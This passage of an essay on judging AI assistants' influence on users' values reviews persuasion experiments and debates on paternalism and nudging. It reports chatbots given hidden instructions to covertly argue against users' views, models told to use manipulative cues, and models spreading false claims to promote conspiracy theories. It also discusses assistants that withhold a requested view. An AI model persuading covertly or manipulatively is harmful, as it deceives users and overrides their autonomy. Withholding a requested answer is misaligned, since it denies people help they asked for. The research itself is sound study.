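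First ratings averaged about 6. By a rough estimate from the formula, regression alone could produce the immediate changes only if first and second ratings correlated at about 0.65 for the high ratings and 0.56 for the low ones. Participants gave both ratings within minutes, so the true correlation was probably higher.

Teng and colleagues also checked this by comparing the pushed ratings with neutral-condition ratings that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Right after the conversations, the pushed ratings had moved, while the matched ones had not changed significantly. The difference was clear for stricter judgements (p = 0.008) and marginal for lenient ones (p = 0.045). This supports an immediate effect in both directions.

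The check is much less convincing for the two-week result, because it compares only the ratings from straight after the conversation with those from two weeks later. High ratings that the chatbot hadn't tried to change fell significantly in that time, while those it had already lowered stayed where they were. The researchers interpret this as lasting persuasion, but it could also mean that the untreated ratings were catching up with the lowered ones. To find out, they would need to compare matched groups from the first rating to the last, which the paper doesn't report. Its claim that the effects grew stronger is also weak, since ratings did not change significantly in either direction between the second and third measurements.

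A better design would randomise which side the chatbot argues for. If it argued for leniency with half the people who gave a 7 and for strictness with the other half, regression to the mean would affect both halves equally. A balanced conversation about the same act would also be a better control than one about cats and dogs, because thinking about nepotism for five minutes may change a rating even if the chatbot doesn't argue for either side.

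Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. But someone can find a chatbot convincing and still notice that it is taking a side, so the researchers would have had to ask participants whether they noticed.

It is also doubtful that anyone's values changed. The researchers chose acts with middling ratings, and people in a pilot study were only moderately confident about them, averaging 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and the overall effect on those ratings had disappeared after two weeks. The study didn't test whether any change extended to new cases, because all the later ratings were of the same eight acts. Someone who has come to care less about nepotism, for example, should also be more forgiving of a head teacher who admits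 a friend's child.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues studied a much larger group for longer and found a much smaller effect. Their topic was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their position whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction. A third group of 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

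This chatbot also argued against people's starting views, so regression to the mean could again have looked like persuasion. Comparison with the control groups solves this problem, because the researchers also scored how far people in those groups moved against their starting views, and all groups should regress equally.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 percentage point for the covert arguments, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 21 for the open conversation.

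The chatbot rarely had a chance to raise the subject. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform partway through to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. Among people who received at least one argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest openings, but their attitudes did not move further.

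The comparison with the open conversation is somewhat unfair, because people in that group answered the questions immediately afterwards, while some in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks before. For people who had an opening within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, although this comparison is not properly randomised. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

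These results shouldn't reassure the worker's evaluator much. The covert chatbot could only try to persuade people when a conversation turned to jobs or money, whereas the worker brings up the parent almost every evening. Three months of those conversations is closer to the study's open conversation than to a single sentence about family duty slipped into a conversation about spreadsheets, which might have little effect. The study also measured support for a policy, and a person could change their mind about basic income while caring about fairness and hard work as much as before.

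People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted it about as much as the control group did, so a survey measuring only trust would not have detected their suspicion.

An evaluator also can't assume that another model would have the same effect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found some were clearly more persuasive than others.

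### Influence without an argument

An assistant can also change attitudes by suggesting words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and their answers to a later survey.

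*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, tested the same idea with biased autocomplete suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' attitudes moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Teng and colleagues note that attitudes shifted even when researchers had warned participants about the bias.

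These experiments are a problem for any process score that looks for bad arguments or manipulative cues, because an autocomplete suggestion may contain neither. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to help with an email declining a promotion, and it keeps suggesting phrases such as "family has to come first". The worker accepts them because they read well, and may later take the email as evidence of their own beliefs. A judge model that examined each suggestion separately would find ordinary, polite wording. To detect the bias, an evaluator would have to compare many suggestions, including those the assistant offers to people accepting promotions.

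Views on the death penalty are closer to values than views on a supplement or a fund, but they are still attitudes to a particular policy. Someone may change their view because they have revised their estimate of how often courts convict innocent people. How a biased assistant affects a population that shares it is a separate question about pluralism.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether process scores predict outcomes. Their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. People discussed policies such as live facial recognition by police, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. They rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on it, for instance by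 signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

About a third of participants read one-sided cards instead of talking to the model. For another third, the model had a hidden goal of winning them over, with instructions not to deceive them. For the rest, it had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues. A judge model looked for eight cues in its replies:

- appeals to guilt
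- appeals to fear
- maligning an outside group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The table gives the results for public policy. "Strengthened" means people moved at least halfway from their starting view to the extreme on the same side. "Changed sides" means they crossed the midpoint.

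| Public policy | Told to use cues | Hidden goal only | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| Strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Cues were more than three times as common when the model was instructed to use them, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two groups that talked to it. The difference in the share of people who changed sides was about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 10, so the study can't rule out an effect of 8 points, which would be large enough to matter.

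Across all three topics, 3 of the 12 comparisons between these two groups showed a significant difference, each time with more change under explicit instructions. In finance, 49% of people strengthened their view under explicit instructions, compared with 42% when the model had only a hidden goal. In health, 59% strengthened their view compared with 50%, and 55% changed sides compared with 41%. The team had validated the judge only on the policy conversations, so it scored only those. As a result, there are no cue counts for finance and health, where telling the model to manipulate people seemed to make a difference.

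The two sets of instructions also differed in more than the cues, since the model given only a hidden goal was told not to invent misinformation and the other was not. A difference in outcomes could therefore come from false claims, and the similarity in policy could result from effects that cancelled out.

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning outsiders and casting doubt on people's surroundings correlated with more change in belief. The model chose when to use each cue, and it may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Guilt would then correlate with less change even if it made people slightly more likely to change, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt trips backfire. The researchers also didn't correct these tests for multiple comparisons, so some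 of the correlations may be due to chance.

The judge's errors may also help explain the weak connection. On clear examples that experts had labelled, the judge was right 95% of the time. On a harder set with many borderline cases, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Random errors in a score weaken its correlation with other measures, so a better judge might reveal a stronger connection.

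The outcome measures didn't always agree. Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to act on their views about policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened those views. A process score that predicted one of these outcomes might not predict the other.

The results also depend on the comparison group. In health, people who talked to the model that had only a hidden goal were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards (50% against 58%). The cards looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually persuasive.

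### False claims and large amounts of information

The share of false claims might be a better process measure, since checkers can often agree on whether a claim is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Everyone started between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale of belief, so regression to the mean could not systematically favour one side.

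In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly, although 27% of its supporting claims were false when it argued for the theory and 12% when it argued against. Standard GPT-4o produced similar results. Arguing for the truth did not consistently change average belief more, but it did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

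People in that experiment also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after they talked to it. But in the paper's later analysis of all four experiments, which included only conversations where the model followed instructions, the model that argued against the theory got better ratings and slightly more trust. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, evaluators shouldn't treat users' trust as a sign of either honesty or deception.

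The third experiment is the best evidence that changing the process can change the outcome. When the researchers told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, the share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and the effect of those arguments on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before. The effect shrank partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, where belief fell sharply. But the effect was also weaker in the conversations where the model did argue for the theory.

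Accuracy is still an incomplete guide. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 in the third. The model could mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context. The models that made the most false claims also didn't have the largest effects. In the fourth experiment, 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims for the theories were false, and belief rose by 16 points. For Claude Opus 4.6, 41% of the claims were false, and belief rose by 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

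The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how a plausible process score could mislead an evaluator. They involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 percentage points of opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that the number of claims also predicts how persuasive humans are, and that limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to human levels.

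The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive in 2025 also made them less accurate. A rubric that gave points for presenting evidence could therefore reward the most persuasive and least accurate conversations. An evaluator needs separate scores for how much information the assistant gives, how accurate that information is, and what the assistant leaves out.

### From opinions to values

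Most of these experiments measured beliefs, attitudes or choices, and several stopped on the same day.

| Study | What it measured | Last measurement of the AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Judgements of eight immoral acts | About two weeks later |
| Velez and colleagues | Support for a universal basic income | End of eight weeks; straight after the open conversation |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Attitudes to social media | Straight after writing |
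| Akbulut and colleagues | Policy views, choices of funds and supplements, small commitments | Same session |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory, willingness to share posts about it | Same session, before and after a correction |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Agreement with political statements | One month later |

The link between process and outcome may be different for values than for political opinions. In the 2025 experiments, supplying facts was better at changing political opinions than moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral concerns. A medical fact might be enough to change a worker's plans, but changing what matters to them might take a vivid story or a month of caring for the parent. A process score that predicts the change in plans could be useless for predicting the change in values.

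Costello and colleagues also measured belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations hadn't covered. In an exploratory analysis, they found that those beliefs had moved in the same direction. A study of values could do the same with moral cases that weren't discussed, and use trade-offs to test whether people's priorities had changed.

To test whether a process score predicts value change, an evaluator should randomly assign people to different versions of the process. One group of workers could talk to an assistant that gives balanced advice, and another to the same assistant with one change, such as not mentioning the strain on carers. The evaluator would score every conversation without knowing the outcomes, then measure people's values after three months and again after a year. A useful score would have to predict which version changed people's values more, and do so across other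 models, topics and countries. Deliberately giving people bad advice about a dying parent would be unethical, so the study would have to use lower-stakes decisions or compare only acceptable versions.

Scores based on people's own reasoning might be better than counts of cues in messages at predicting how long new values last. For example, workers who can state the best opposing case may be more likely to hold the same values a year later. Even if the scores predicted this well, they wouldn't show whether the new values are good, because a bad value can last as long as a good one.

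## Paternalism under each criterion

If an evaluator could measure people's values accurately and knew which values were good, an outcome-based criterion would favour whichever assistant moved the most people towards those values, whether or not they had asked for it. If the evaluator thinks people live better when they put family first, an assistant that quietly brings the worker round to that view scores higher than one that helps the worker think and leaves them as career-minded as before.

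This is the charge of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives three conditions for it: someone interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will benefit that person. The quiet assistant lacks consent even if the worker never objects, because the worker doesn't know what it is doing. Good intentions don't make the method acceptable. Klenk points out that persuasion towards healthier behaviour or better learning can still use manipulative means.

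An AI system may have no beliefs about anyone's welfare, so it could seem unable to meet the third condition. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit through ignorance or by accident. A developer who trains an assistant on outcome scores replaces the user's judgement of a good life with the evaluator's, even if nobody at the company thinks of it that way.

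Adding independence to the outcome-based criterion's list of good values, as a way to penalize steering, would not rule out manipulation. The criterion covers only the values people hold afterwards, so an assistant could still manipulate someone into valuing independence. That person would hold the right value without having had any say in acquiring it.

### Means and ends

Paternalism about means overrides how people pursue their goals, while paternalism about ends overrides the goals themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with road safety. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience, a seat belt law serves a goal they already have. A helmet law overrides the goal of a motorcyclist who prefers the wind in their hair to extra safety. Similarly, an assistant that gives an unrequested reminder to visit on Sunday helps a worker who always meant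 to go, but one that decides the worker should care less about promotion is overriding an end.

Changing someone's values goes further than a helmet law. A motorcyclist who has to wear a helmet still loves feeling the wind, and can resent the law and campaign against it. If an AI system removed that love instead, the motorcyclist would no longer have a reason to complain.

Cholbi explains why interference with ends is generally worse. He argues that paternalists substitute their own judgement for someone else's because they think it is better. The wrong is greater when they interfere with an ability more central to the person's identity, and when the interference shows more distrust. Reminding the worker of something implies that they are forgetful, whereas campaigning to change what they care about implies that they can't be trusted to decide the purpose of their own life. Cholbi thinks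 a large enough benefit can outweigh this objection, so paternalism isn't always wrong overall. An evaluator therefore has to consider both the size of the benefit and the kind of interference.

The distinction between means and ends stops being useful if the evaluator describes ends too broadly. If the evaluator describes the worker's end as "a good life", then putting the career first counts only as a means to it, and an assistant could replace almost any value while claiming to serve what the worker really wants. To prevent this, the evaluator should record people's ends in their own words before the influence starts.

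### Better off, as judged by themselves

The closest precedent for this problem is the debate over nudging. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended policies that steer people's choices without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. For example, employers can enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein's test was whether a policy makes people better off, "as judged by themselves".

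Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, says that the test was meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to escape the charge of paternalism. He compares a good nudge to a satnav, which is supposed to find a better route than the driver would but leaves the driver to choose the destination.

The test works well when people have a clear goal. In Sunstein's examples, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad that his doctor texts him. Ted wants to stop smoking, and graphic pictures on the packet help him quit. Both men approve of the result by standards they held beforehand.

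Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, accepts the test for self-control problems like Ted's but doubts that many people think they have such problems. Sunstein had surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue with self-control. Sugden replied that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge, and proposed counting how many people choose to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. Evaluators could likewise count how many users turn on a setting that lets an assistant push them, which is better evidence than asking whether they would like to be pushed.

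The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raised a different objection in 2010, which *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes at length. They argue that nudges leave people's options open but reduce people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation when the nudges work by something other than rational persuasion. They imagine a government that gets people to brush their teeth by flashing subliminal messages on television. They think this could threaten liberty, broadly understood, more than fining drivers who don't wear seat belts, because a driver who gives in to the threat of a fine has still made a choice. They call shaping people's choices for their own benefit "alarmingly intrusive".

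Hausman and Welch allow some exceptions. Shaping is permissible where it is unavoidable, and it is less troubling where people would have chosen just as badly without it. Cooling-off periods can even improve people's choices, because they counter hasty decisions without favouring any option. The worker's assistant would do something similar if it suggested waiting a week before resigning. Opening each evening's conversation with a childhood memory would be closer to the subliminal message.

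Part of this objection remains even when the person reasons well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged, but that designers can then rely on them to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. An assistant could give the worker only sound arguments for moving home and leave the worker to draw the conclusion. An evaluator who tested the worker's reasoning might find no fault with it.

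### When the influence changes the judge

The test gives no clear answer when people's judgement depends on the nudge. In another of Sunstein's examples, an insurer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the insurer had instead enrolled her in an expensive plan with better cover, she would have preferred that one. In both cases, she would say the enrolment made her better off. Sunstein accepts that someone then has to ask directly which plan is better for her welfare. He acknowledges the worry that a nudge can produce its own approval, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother.

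Sugden thinks the problem is more serious. Sunstein describes Thomas, who agrees to an operation after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Sugden adds that, shortly before surgery, Thomas might read a website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. If his judgement depends on how someone presents the options, the doctor can't use it to decide how to present them. Nor can the doctor simply appeal to the preferences Thomas would have without bias or error. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, argues that this standard conflicts with the finding in behavioural economics that people have no stable ranking of their options.

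The worker could be in Mary's position. One assistant might have led them to put family first and another to commit more strongly to their career, and they might have been content with either life. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for life-changing experiences. They suggest that direct evidence about welfare might settle such cases, despite serious questions about whether the goods involved can be compared.

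The test can also permit a nudge that seems plainly wrong. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) imagines a government that nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. The new parent bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes. Requiring approval both before and after would block this nudge, but Pettigrew shows that it would still permit one where the person slightly prefers parenthood beforehand and still prefers it afterwards, but comes to place a low value on both parenthood and a child-free life.

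| | Staying child-free | Becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Pettigrew's solution is to apply the test to the weighted average of the person's selves. Suppose that, before adopting, the person gives the present self three-quarters of the weight. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores

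$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 128 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 12 = 99,$$

which is less than the 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge fails. For the happy parent, it scores

$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 128 = 38,$$

against 12 for staying child-free. The nudge therefore passes, although Pettigrew had used this very case to show what was wrong with the original test.

The result depends heavily on how strongly the later self feels. The happy parent's earlier preference would win only if the earlier self had more than about 97% of the weight. An AI system that could create intense attachments would therefore pass this test easily. Pettigrew allows people to ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but a career-minded worker is unlikely to find devotion to a parent abhorrent. Pettigrew also recognises that many people have never decided how much weight their future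 selves deserve, so an evaluator would have no weights to measure for them.

One of Pettigrew's points is easy to apply, though. An evaluator should ask the worker both whether they are glad they moved home and whether they are glad the assistant influenced them.

### Insisting that people think for themselves

Process-based criteria can be paternalistic too. Suppose the worker has thought about the move for months, has heard the arguments on both sides, and asks the assistant what it would do. Under the rubric Sharma and colleagues used, a direct answer could count as moderate potential for value distortion. An assistant trained to avoid that rating might ask another question about what matters most to the worker instead of giving the answer the worker asked for.

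Sharma and colleagues believe that each person must discover their own values, and that an AI system that substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering people, however well-intentioned it is. But they say that deferring to others isn't disempowering in itself. Children appropriately defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority. They suggest that people's approval of conversations with more potential for distortion could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Their rubric measures the potential for harm, so a developer who trained an assistant to score well on it would discourage harmless as well as harmful deference.

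On Cholbi's account, silence can be paternalistic because withholding information for another person's benefit is an attempt to regulate that person's thinking, as open intervention is. An assistant that withholds its view so that the worker will think harder fits this description. The case is less clear under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition. One of its standard examples of interference is withholding information that the person has a right to, and the worker may have no right to an assistant's opinion. The worker can also ask a friend instead.

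Bondy (2024) defines epistemic paternalism roughly as interfering in other people's inquiry for their own epistemic benefit, such as a better understanding of the question. If an assistant refused to answer until the worker stated the best opposing case, it might improve their reasoning, but it would be paternalistic in this sense if they hadn't agreed to the exercise.

Even offering good reasons may be disrespectful. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that rational persuasion can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of someone's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a matter theirs to decide. For instance, the worker might mention that they have resigned and receive five unrequested reasons to reconsider. A reply to Tsai, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees that giving reasons isn't always respectful but holds that the wrong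 lies in going against the person's will. Bondy also disputes Tsai's view, arguing that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the premise that giving people reasons on moral matters is an essential way of recognising their rational agency.

The version based on the person's will is the easiest for an evaluator to apply. A transcript can show whether the worker invited reasons and whether the assistant stopped when asked, but not whether an AI system distrusted anyone. Raising one relevant objection to the resignation seems compatible with respect, but repeating it every evening doesn't, even if every argument is sound.

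Supporters of a process-based criterion can reply that some kinds of deference are harder to undo than others. Someone who lets an assistant choose a restaurant can easily choose the next one themselves, but someone who regularly lets it decide what is worth caring about risks losing independent judgement, as Klenk warns, and may stop noticing when the assistant is wrong. This is a good reason to watch for repeated deference, but a weak reason to penalise a single direct answer. An assistant can give its view, explain it briefly and mention the main objection to it. The evaluator can also check for the opposite fault, withholding a view when asked, by sampling conversations in which users clearly wanted one and counting how often the assistant returned the question instead.

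### Consent given in advance

Much of this influence stops being paternalistic if the person has agreed to it. Cholbi holds that consent negates paternalism, and the standard definition requires that the person has not consented. Sugden makes a similar point against Sunstein's satnav example, arguing that "paternalism" loses its useful meaning if it covers all expertise that people choose to hire, including that of car mechanics and gardeners.

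People hire coaches to push them, and some see a therapist partly to change what matters to them. The worker could likewise tell the assistant in the first week to challenge them whenever they use work as an excuse. An evaluator who saw only one evening's conversation from the tenth week might mistake the agreed challenge for unwanted pressure, so the evaluator also needs to see the original agreement.

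Agreeing to a coach doesn't mean agreeing to every result of the coaching. A worker who asked for help managing time hasn't consented to a campaign about family duty. Consent also has to be informed, which is difficult when nobody can fully imagine the life the coaching might lead to. Sharma and colleagues warn that deference can do harm, especially where people haven't given informed consent or safeguards are inadequate. They note that doctors, who hold similar power over patients, must have substantial ethical training. Accepting an app's terms of service is a much weaker form of consent than agreeing to a specific aim, methods, period and way to stop.

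People may also change their minds about the agreement. Many of the gamblers who locked their accounts would defend the lock even if they resented it that evening, but the lock only stops them from betting, and it expires. If an assistant kept trying to change the worker's values after the worker had told it to stop, it would be altering the judgement the worker needs to decide whether the agreement was a mistake. A request to stop should therefore end the persuasion, whatever the worker agreed to at the start.

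### A person in crisis

After four days with almost no sleep, the worker writes that the parent would be better off without them and that nothing they used to care about matters any more. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations had the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

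Under an outcome-based criterion, the worker's survival matters most, followed by whether they come to care again about the things that made life worth living. Almost anything that achieved these outcomes could be acceptable, including a comforting lie. Under a process-based criterion, the lie would count against the assistant. But if this criterion were applied mechanically, a balanced discussion of whether the worker's life matters could count in the assistant's favor, even though it would be dangerous. A defender of the outcome-based criterion can argue that no later deliberation will undo a death.

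The process-based criterion can allow paternalism in a crisis, because it protects people's capacity to weigh reasons, and a crisis can temporarily take that capacity away. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge. Soft paternalism allows a bystander who can't warn the traveller to hold them back long enough to find out whether they know about the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who know they are prone to depression might all agree in advance to short-term intervention against suicide. An assistant may therefore urge the worker to get emergency help and stay with someone, and may refuse to give information that would make self-harm easier. The emergency doesn't entitle it to spend the night persuading the worker that family is all that matters.

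The evaluator should record the signs of crisis, how quickly the assistant directed the worker to human help, anything false it said, and whether it tried to change values unrelated to safety. The evaluator should also compare the worker's values after recovery with those from before the crisis. An evaluator who used the worker's values on the night of the crisis as the baseline would credit the assistant with changes that came from sleep and treatment.

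### A child or an adolescent

Mill put the burden of proof on those who object to paternalism toward children and on those who defend it toward adults of sound mind. A nine-year-old who asks an assistant whether it is all right to lie to a friend counts as a child, but a sixteen-year-old who asks whether to leave the family's religion falls somewhere in between.

A firm answer to the nine-year-old can satisfy both criteria. It meets an outcome-based criterion if the child comes to care about honesty. It can meet a process-based criterion if the assistant gives a reason the child can understand and leaves them able to question it later. Hare took a similar view of parents who teach morals dogmatically. The criteria require different judgments about the answer to the sixteen-year-old. An outcome-based evaluator would need a view on whether leaving the religion is better, while a process-based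 evaluator would ask whether the assistant explained the considerations fairly, without pressure toward either choice.

The best argument for judging an assistant's influence on children by its outcomes is that classmates and advertisers will influence their values even if the assistant holds back. Young people may also reason their way into something harmful because they lack experience. But children can't give the informed consent that would excuse a coach's influence on an adult, and their later approval is especially weak evidence because the influence may have helped to form the adult who gives it. Children's deference to their parents also doesn't justify deference to a commercial product, which lacks a parent's knowledge of the child and responsibility for them.

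An evaluator should record the user's age, whether the assistant knew or guessed it, what the parents agreed to, and what the young person understood about the assistant. The evaluator should also note whether the assistant taught something that nearly everyone accepts or took a side on a disputed question, and whether it encouraged the child to hide the conversations from trusted adults. Parental consent isn't decisive, since a sixteen-year-old with doubts about the family's religion may have good reason to want privacy. Results for different ages should go in separate columns, because directness that suits a nine-year-old could be overbearing for a sixteen-year-old.

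### An adult who asks to lose a value

A year later, the worker notices that they rank everyone they meet by job title. They dislike this and ask the assistant to talk them out of caring about status. This resembles Ted's wish to stop smoking, except that the worker wants to change a value rather than a behavior.

A process-based criterion can allow a lot of influence here. Franklin and colleagues cite an account of autonomy that rules out hidden influence but accepts changes people bring about in themselves, such as by deliberately working on their own character. Because the worker asked for help, the assistant may argue only one side, send daily reminders and suggest exercises. It still shouldn't invent studies showing that people who care about status die young. The worker agreed to persuasion, not deception, and the change may not last if the worker learns that the studies are fake.

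An outcome-based criterion that uses the worker's earlier values gives a mixed verdict, because at that time the worker both cared about status and wished they didn't. Franklin and colleagues argue that a weak preference about one's own preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong one. The worker might make the same request after one bad evening at a party as after years of discomfort, but only the years of discomfort would justify a sustained effort to change the value.

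The request may also be the result of someone else's pressure. A person whose partner has called their ambition selfish for ten years might ask, in nearly the same words, to be talked out of wanting a career. An evaluator who checks only for consent would approve, but one who considers outcomes would see that losing the ambition could leave this person dependent on the partner. A careful process-based evaluator can also find a problem by examining where the wish came from. The assistant could ask about this once before it starts, without making the person justify the request to get help. It could also begin by helping the worker act differently towards people, which is easier to reverse than a change in what the worker cares about.

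The record should include the wording and date of the request, how long the worker had felt this way, whether anyone was pressuring them, which methods they agreed to and how they could stop. The evaluator should then check for changes the worker didn't ask for. If the worker stopped caring about status but also stopped caring about doing their job well, the influence went beyond the request. The worker's prior approval carries particular weight in this case, as long as earlier conversations with the assistant didn't produce the wish.

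## Pluralism and disagreement about good end states

The worker who wanted to care less about status had already decided which outcome would be better. Most users haven't, so an evaluator who scores outcomes has to decide for them. Suppose two evaluators study the same assistant. One believes adults owe their parents care in old age, and gives the assistant credit when users move home. The other believes adults should build lives of their own, and counts the same moves against it. They may agree on every fact, including how many users moved and how many are content, and still disagree about whether the assistant did well.

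An outcome-based criterion can't be applied until someone has ranked the end states. A process-based criterion doesn't run into this problem so quickly, because both evaluators can object to the invented stories of parents who died alone, whichever way those stories pushed people.

A list of objective goods doesn't rank them, and there may be no correct ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that perfectionists, who believe in such goods, can also think that several of them are roughly equal or impossible to compare. There may be no fact about whether a life rich in friendship is better than one rich in understanding. If the same is true of family and career, there is no single correct way to weight them.

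### Ways to avoid a ranking

The evaluator could score only a short list of minimum goods, such as health and friendship, but even this list is less widely shared than it seems. Some monks give up most of their friendships, and hunger strikers give up their health, for reasons that many people respect. Even when people do agree on a value, promoting it isn't necessarily neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a society that firmly agrees on one religion, where a state that promoted the religion would not look neutral. Similarly, in a town where everyone thinks daughters should be the caregivers, a standard based on local agreement would reward an assistant for persuading daughters to give up their jobs.

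Scoring people by their own standards avoids the need for a common ranking of values. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) move toward this in *DiverValue-Bench*, which tests models against the values of people in 74 countries or regions. But a person's values may differ from those typical of their country. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) argues that language models lose what is distinctive about individuals when they adapt to a culture.

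Even a person's own standard may reflect a lack of options. The philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides he never wanted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* gives Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, a poor working woman in India who thought her husband's abuse was painful but part of a woman's lot. An assistant that helped her put up with the abuse could score well by her own standard.

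Another option is to require unanimity, as ParetoUD does among the possible versions of one person. Among different people, this would mean promoting a value only if everyone exposed to the influence agrees. One objector among a million users could then block almost anything, while employers, advertisers and relatives would go on shaping people's values without unanimous consent.

A public body, such as a regulator or a citizens' panel, could also decide, and people could then question the decision and replace those who made it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that arrangements for coordination work only while participants accept them, and that legitimacy erodes when the public has no part in consequential decisions. But a fair vote doesn't show that the winning way of life is better, and an assistant used in many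 countries would have to answer to many publics. A public body is therefore better placed to set minimum standards than to rank ways of life.

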